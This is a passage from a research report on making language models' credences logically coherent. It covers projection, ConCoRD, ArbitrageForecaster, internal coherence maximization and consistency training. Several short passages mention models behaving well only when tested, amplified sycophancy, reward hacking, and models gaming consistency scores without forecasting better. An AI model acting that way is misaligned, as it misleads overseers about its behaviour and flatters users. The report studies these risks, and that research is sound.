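| No change | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Projection | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Full hedge | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Full confidence | 1 and 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

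Projection lowers the error by 0.02 whether or not A is true. Hedging and full confidence each lower it in one case and raise it in the other. A coherent pair has a lower error than the original in both cases only if its credence in A is between about 0.684 and 0.707.

For any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every consistent world. De Finetti discovered this for squared error, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* proves it for every continuous proper scoring rule. The first section used the other half of the theorem, that no forecast scores better than a coherent forecast in every consistent world.

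The proof relies on the hull being convex. Moving a forecast from outside the hull to the nearest point in it therefore brings the forecast closer to every consistent world. The squared error in each world falls by at least the squared distance moved, here 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Other proper scoring rules use different measures of distance, so their nearest points differ. The logarithmic score gives 0.71 and 0.29 for this pair.

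The guaranteed gain is small unless the contradiction is large. For a statement and its negation, it is half the square of the amount by which the two credences exceed 1 in total, so credences that sum to 1.1 gain only 0.005. Credences that are already coherent don't change, however wrong they are.

The guarantee also covers only the total score over the listed statements. If A is true, projection lowers the credence in A from 0.8 to 0.7, which makes that answer worse but improves the answer on not-A by more. Answers on statements outside the list may get worse too. The guarantee depends on the scoring rule, and *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) examines which rules support such a guarantee. Absolute error, which isn't a proper score, gives the original pair and its projection the same total whether A is true or false.

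A training objective can approximate projection by adding a coherence loss to a squared anchor:

(p − 0.8)² + (r − 0.4)² + μ(p + r − 1)²

Here p and r are the trained credences in A and not-A, and μ is the penalty weight on incoherence. The loss is lowest when 0.2μ/(1 + 2μ) is subtracted from each credence. That gives 0.73 and 0.33 at μ = 1, and approaches 0.7 and 0.3 as μ grows. Every positive μ lowers the total error whether or not A is true. This is a large advantage over a confidence term, whose best weight depends on how often the model is right. The result holds exactly only when each credence can change independently, which isn't the case in a neural network.

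Projection can also combine forecasts from several sources. Suppose one forecaster gives A 0.8, a second gives A 0.7, and a third, who was asked only about not-A, gives it 0.4. Projecting all three together gives A a credence of 0.7, the average of 0.8, 0.7 and the 0.6 implied by the third forecast. With a plain negation, projection is the same as averaging, but it also works when the forecasters answered questions about conjunctions or consequences of A, where no simple average exists. A designer can give a more trusted forecaster more weight in the distance, but choosing that weight requires knowledge of past accuracy.

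### Correcting a model's answers without retraining

*Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) presents ConCoRD, a method that corrects a batch of answers after a model has produced them. A base model proposes answers with probabilities, and a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, checks how the answers relate. In one illustration, the base model's top answer for the capital of both Afghanistan and Georgia is Tbilisi. The second model detects the contradiction, and ConCoRD changes the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul, the base model's second choice.

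ConCoRD scores each way of labeling the statements true or false by multiplying one factor per statement and one per violated relation. A statement labeled true contributes its odds under the base model, p/(1 − p), and one labeled false contributes 1. A violated relation contributes 1 minus the second model's confidence in that relation. A solver searches for the labeling with the highest product.

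Suppose the base model assigns "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.9, and the second model assigns a probability of 0.95 that this implies "a sparrow has feet". The last two columns show the products for two credences in "a sparrow has feet".

| Bird | Feet | Product if "feet" has 0.4 | Product if "feet" has 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 6.00 | 0.47 |
| true | false | 0.45 | 0.45 |
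| false | true | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| false | false | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ConCoRD can use a model's confident belief that a sparrow is a bird to correct a hesitant mistake about its feet. But if the model is confident in the mistake, ConCoRD concludes that a sparrow isn't a bird, which adds a second wrong answer. Mitchell and colleagues noticed a related problem, in which a few false consequences overturn a belief whose other consequences are all true, and they adjusted the factors to make this less likely.

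A parameter β between 0 and 1 sets how heavily ConCoRD weighs the base model's answers against the relations. ConCoRD returns the base model's answers at β = 1 and ignores them at β = 0, where every consistent labeling scores equally well. If all the relations were implications, answering "no" to every question would be one such labeling.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank, a set of 12,636 yes-or-no facts about 85 entities. They scored answers with F1, which combines precision and recall, because most of the right answers are "no". For the smaller of two question-answering models, ConCoRD raised F1 from 0.831 to 0.914 and the share of relevant constraints satisfied from 0.835 to 0.920. For the larger model, it raised F1 from 0.855 to 0.931. On questions about images, it raised one model's accuracy by five percentage points.

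These are large gains, but they don't follow from the dominance theorem. ConCoRD outputs a consistent world rather than adjusted credences. That world is a corner of the hull, so ConCoRD can lose accuracy in some worlds. It also brings in outside knowledge through the second model. ConCoRD needs no retraining, but it does need some labels. Mitchell and colleagues tuned β on labeled facts about other entities and found that the best value varied between problems.

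### Arbitrage between related forecasts

Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, which stays closer to the theorem. It takes a question, generates logically related ones, and asks a language model for a forecast on each. It then computes the consistent forecasts that would earn a bettor the largest guaranteed profit against the model's forecasts, and returns the new forecast for the first question. If the model gives 0.8 to a statement and 0.4 to its negation, ArbitrageForecaster returns 0.71 for the statement, which is the projection under the logarithmic score.

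The output can still be inconsistent, because the program handles each question separately. If the model gives a question 0.5, a paraphrase 0.6, and a paraphrase of that paraphrase 0.7, the program answers about 0.55 to the original question and 0.65 to the first paraphrase, so the two answers still disagree. Applying the procedure to its own output reduces such gaps, but each repetition requires more model calls.

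Paleka and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o-mini with up to four rounds. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, most of all on negation. Correcting for negation and paraphrase together improved both. But the researchers saw no reliable improvement on other checks or in accuracy against the actual outcomes.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a better total over all the related questions. ArbitrageForecaster reports a forecast for only one of them. Correcting for negation in effect averages a direct forecast with one inferred from the negated question. Averaging helps if the two forecasts contain different errors of similar size, does nothing if the model makes the same error on both, and hurts if the negated question is harder for the model to judge.

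Paleka and colleagues suggest that developers could train a model on the output of repeated corrections, but they warn that the model could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting better. They propose an adversary that keeps generating new checks the model is likely to fail. However, a model that gives every world equal weight would pass those checks too, as the first section showed.

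### Internal coherence maximization

Both of those methods start from answers to individual questions. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* that failed on the sun poems, instead searches for a whole set of true-or-false labels. It scores a set D by

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

P(D) is mutual predictability. To compute it, the program hides each label in turn, shows the pretrained model all the other labeled examples, and adds up the log-probabilities the model gives to the hidden labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as when two different answers to the same mathematics problem are both labeled true.

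The weight α starts at 50 and drops to 20 or 30 if the search accepts new labels too slowly. The authors set it without labeled data. At α = 50, lowering the probability of one label from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces U by 5.9 points, while a contradiction reduces it by one point, or two if the sum counts the pair in both orders. This probably explains why maximizing U alone left many contradictions. The authors added a separate repair step, which makes consistency more like a constraint than a penalty.

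The search works as follows:

1. Give eight examples random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick an example, favoring those logically related to ones already labeled, and give it the label the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. Repair contradictions by trying every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keeping the one with the highest U.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls, keep it with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

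Occasionally accepting a worse set of labels helps the search recover from early mistakes. Even when all eight starting labels were wrong, accuracy on one task dropped only moderately.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama models that learned from ICM's labels with that of two alternatives. The CCS figures use the best layer and the better of the two readings. Chance is roughly 50%.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from people or answer keys |
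|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful response (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

ICM also produced labels for 5,000 pairs of responses, which were used to train a reward model and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

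The two terms of U rule out different trivial solutions. Labeling everything "true" makes each label easy to predict from the others, but it breaks the consistency rules. Without those rules, the search almost always ended with that labeling on Alpaca, though rarely on TruthfulQA. Consistent but random labels have low mutual predictability. So do reversed labels, because the frozen pretrained model already associates "true" with true statements. Mutual predictability therefore distinguishes correct labels from reversed ones, which the CCS loss does not.

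ICM has no separate confidence term, but it labels everything either true or false, so it can't assign intermediate probabilities. Mutual predictability also acts partly as a confidence term, because it rewards labels that the model can predict with near certainty. *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) makes this comparison. It reports that a probe built on mutual predictability did about as well as CCS, and describes both as ways of maximizing a margin.

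They also tested which parts of ICM matter. Their simple alternative feeds a model's predictions back to it as examples and fixes contradictions after each round. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap between the model's accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with correctly labeled examples. Even randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of that gap, apparently because examples of any kind make the task clearer. High scores on these datasets are therefore weaker evidence for ICM's particular objective than they first seem.

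Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, although its authors confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labeled 256 examples. They also found that the TruthfulQA consistency rule leaks correct answers, because it groups responses by their true labels. For example, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers to one question about cities, so the rule requires all four to get the same label. Once a model correctly labels one as wrong, the rule gives it the correct label for the other three, so the TruthfulQA result should count for less than the others.

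### The position paper on self-consistency

Pres and colleagues make the broadest case for training on consistency. They argue that standard training, which evaluates each response by itself, misses failures that appear only across responses, such as a model changing its answer to match the user's stated opinion. They propose a consistency function φ, which scores a group of inputs and outputs as 0 if the outputs stand in the required relation and −1 if they don't.

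The required relation can be that answers stay the same, as when two users with different opinions ask the same question. It can also be that answers change to match new information, so a model that learns a new fact should reject the claims that fact contradicts. A third kind of relation is between a model's descriptions of itself and its behavior. For example, a model that claims 70% accuracy on mathematics questions should get about 70% right. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that checking this last relation requires the correct answers to the questions.

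One of their three training methods resembles projection. It moves the model toward the closest distribution over answers that satisfies the constraint. They note that in practice, developers usually sample answers to related questions, discard the inconsistent groups, and train the model on the rest.

Training a model on only its coherent samples gives a different result from projecting its credences. Suppose a model answers "yes" to A 80% of the time and, independently, "yes" to not-A 40% of the time. It answers yes to A and no to not-A in 48% of samples, and the reverse in 8%. Discarding the other 44% leaves A true in 48 of every 56 samples, so a model that learns this mix perfectly ends at 0.86 for A and 0.14 for not-A, whereas projection gives 0.7 and 0.3. Even a coherent model at 0.7 and 0.3 moves to 0.84 and 0.16. The distance minimized here is the semantic loss from neuro-symbolic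 learning, which also pushes independent answers toward certainty.

Pres and colleagues argue that defining φ is easier than defining good behavior. They say that judging whether two responses agree is easier than writing a good response, so language models can do the judging. They also address the objection that larger general-purpose models have often overtaken models with structure built in by hand. They respond that their proposal adds structure to the training signal and leaves the architecture unchanged.

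They concede that a model might satisfy φ with "overly conservative behaviors that trivially avoid contradiction". They suggest two remedies, both anchors. Developers can train on consistency together with ordinary objectives that reward helpful and specific answers, or they can add consistency training afterwards with a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. The first remedy requires labels or human ratings again, and the second depends on the pretrained model's beliefs.

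They leave open how much capability a model loses when consistency makes it rigid. They also consider whether strong consistency pressure could push a model to represent itself as a single agent, which might help it notice when people are testing it and behave well only then. They don't consider this risk a decisive objection, because a model that describes its own behavior reliably should be easier to audit. But this assumes the model describes itself honestly, and they accept that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty.

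In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied consistency training to models that already had a known flaw. The training suppressed reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a scoring system) in some models but amplified sycophancy in others. A model that always flatters is consistent, so a consistency score gives no reason to expect it to flatter less. They recommend repeating safety evaluations after consistency training.

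### When the anchor fails

An anchor can only be as good as the beliefs it preserves. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) formalizes this for methods such as ICM and debate, proving that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. The paper uses "coherence" to mean the joint probability that the pretrained model gives to a set of answers, which is closer to mutual predictability than to coherence as defined in this report.

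Confidently wrong base credences violate this condition. If A is true and a model assigns 0.1 to A and 0.8 to its negation, projection changes these to 0.15 and 0.85. The total squared error falls only from 1.45 to 1.445, and the model is still wrong. Logical relations can correct a mistaken belief only when it conflicts with correct beliefs that the model holds more firmly. The sparrow example shows the reverse, and logical relations cannot correct a misconception that is consistent with the model's other beliefs.

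Canavan and colleagues created a mild version of this problem by adding a character to GSM8K prompts who agreed with one of the two proposed solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points, while changing the punctuation or verb tense of a solution usually lowered it by less than five. They tested repeated prompting with the model's own predictions as a less compute-intensive stand-in for ICM, so the result is only indirect evidence about ICM.

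An anchor also fails if it changes with the model. Projection alone avoids this problem, because projecting credences that are already coherent doesn't change them. But repeated filtering can raise a credence without new evidence. If each round filters samples from the newly trained model, a credence of 0.7 becomes 0.84, then 0.97, then more than 0.99. If every round filters samples from the original model, the credence stays at 0.84 after the first round.

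Shrivastava and colleagues saw a similar difference in practice. They trained models on self-generated labels, using the updated model to produce new labels during training. With about 2,000 examples, this nearly matched training on correct labels. With about 30,000, some runs collapsed to 50–55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented the collapse.

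With small training sets, however, one of the simple methods did significantly worse with fixed labels than with updated ones. With fixed labels, the two other methods in that comparison gained nothing from the larger datasets, while correct labels added about ten percentage points. Fixed labels keep the model from drifting, but they also keep the original model's mistakes in the training data after the model has learned enough to correct some of them.
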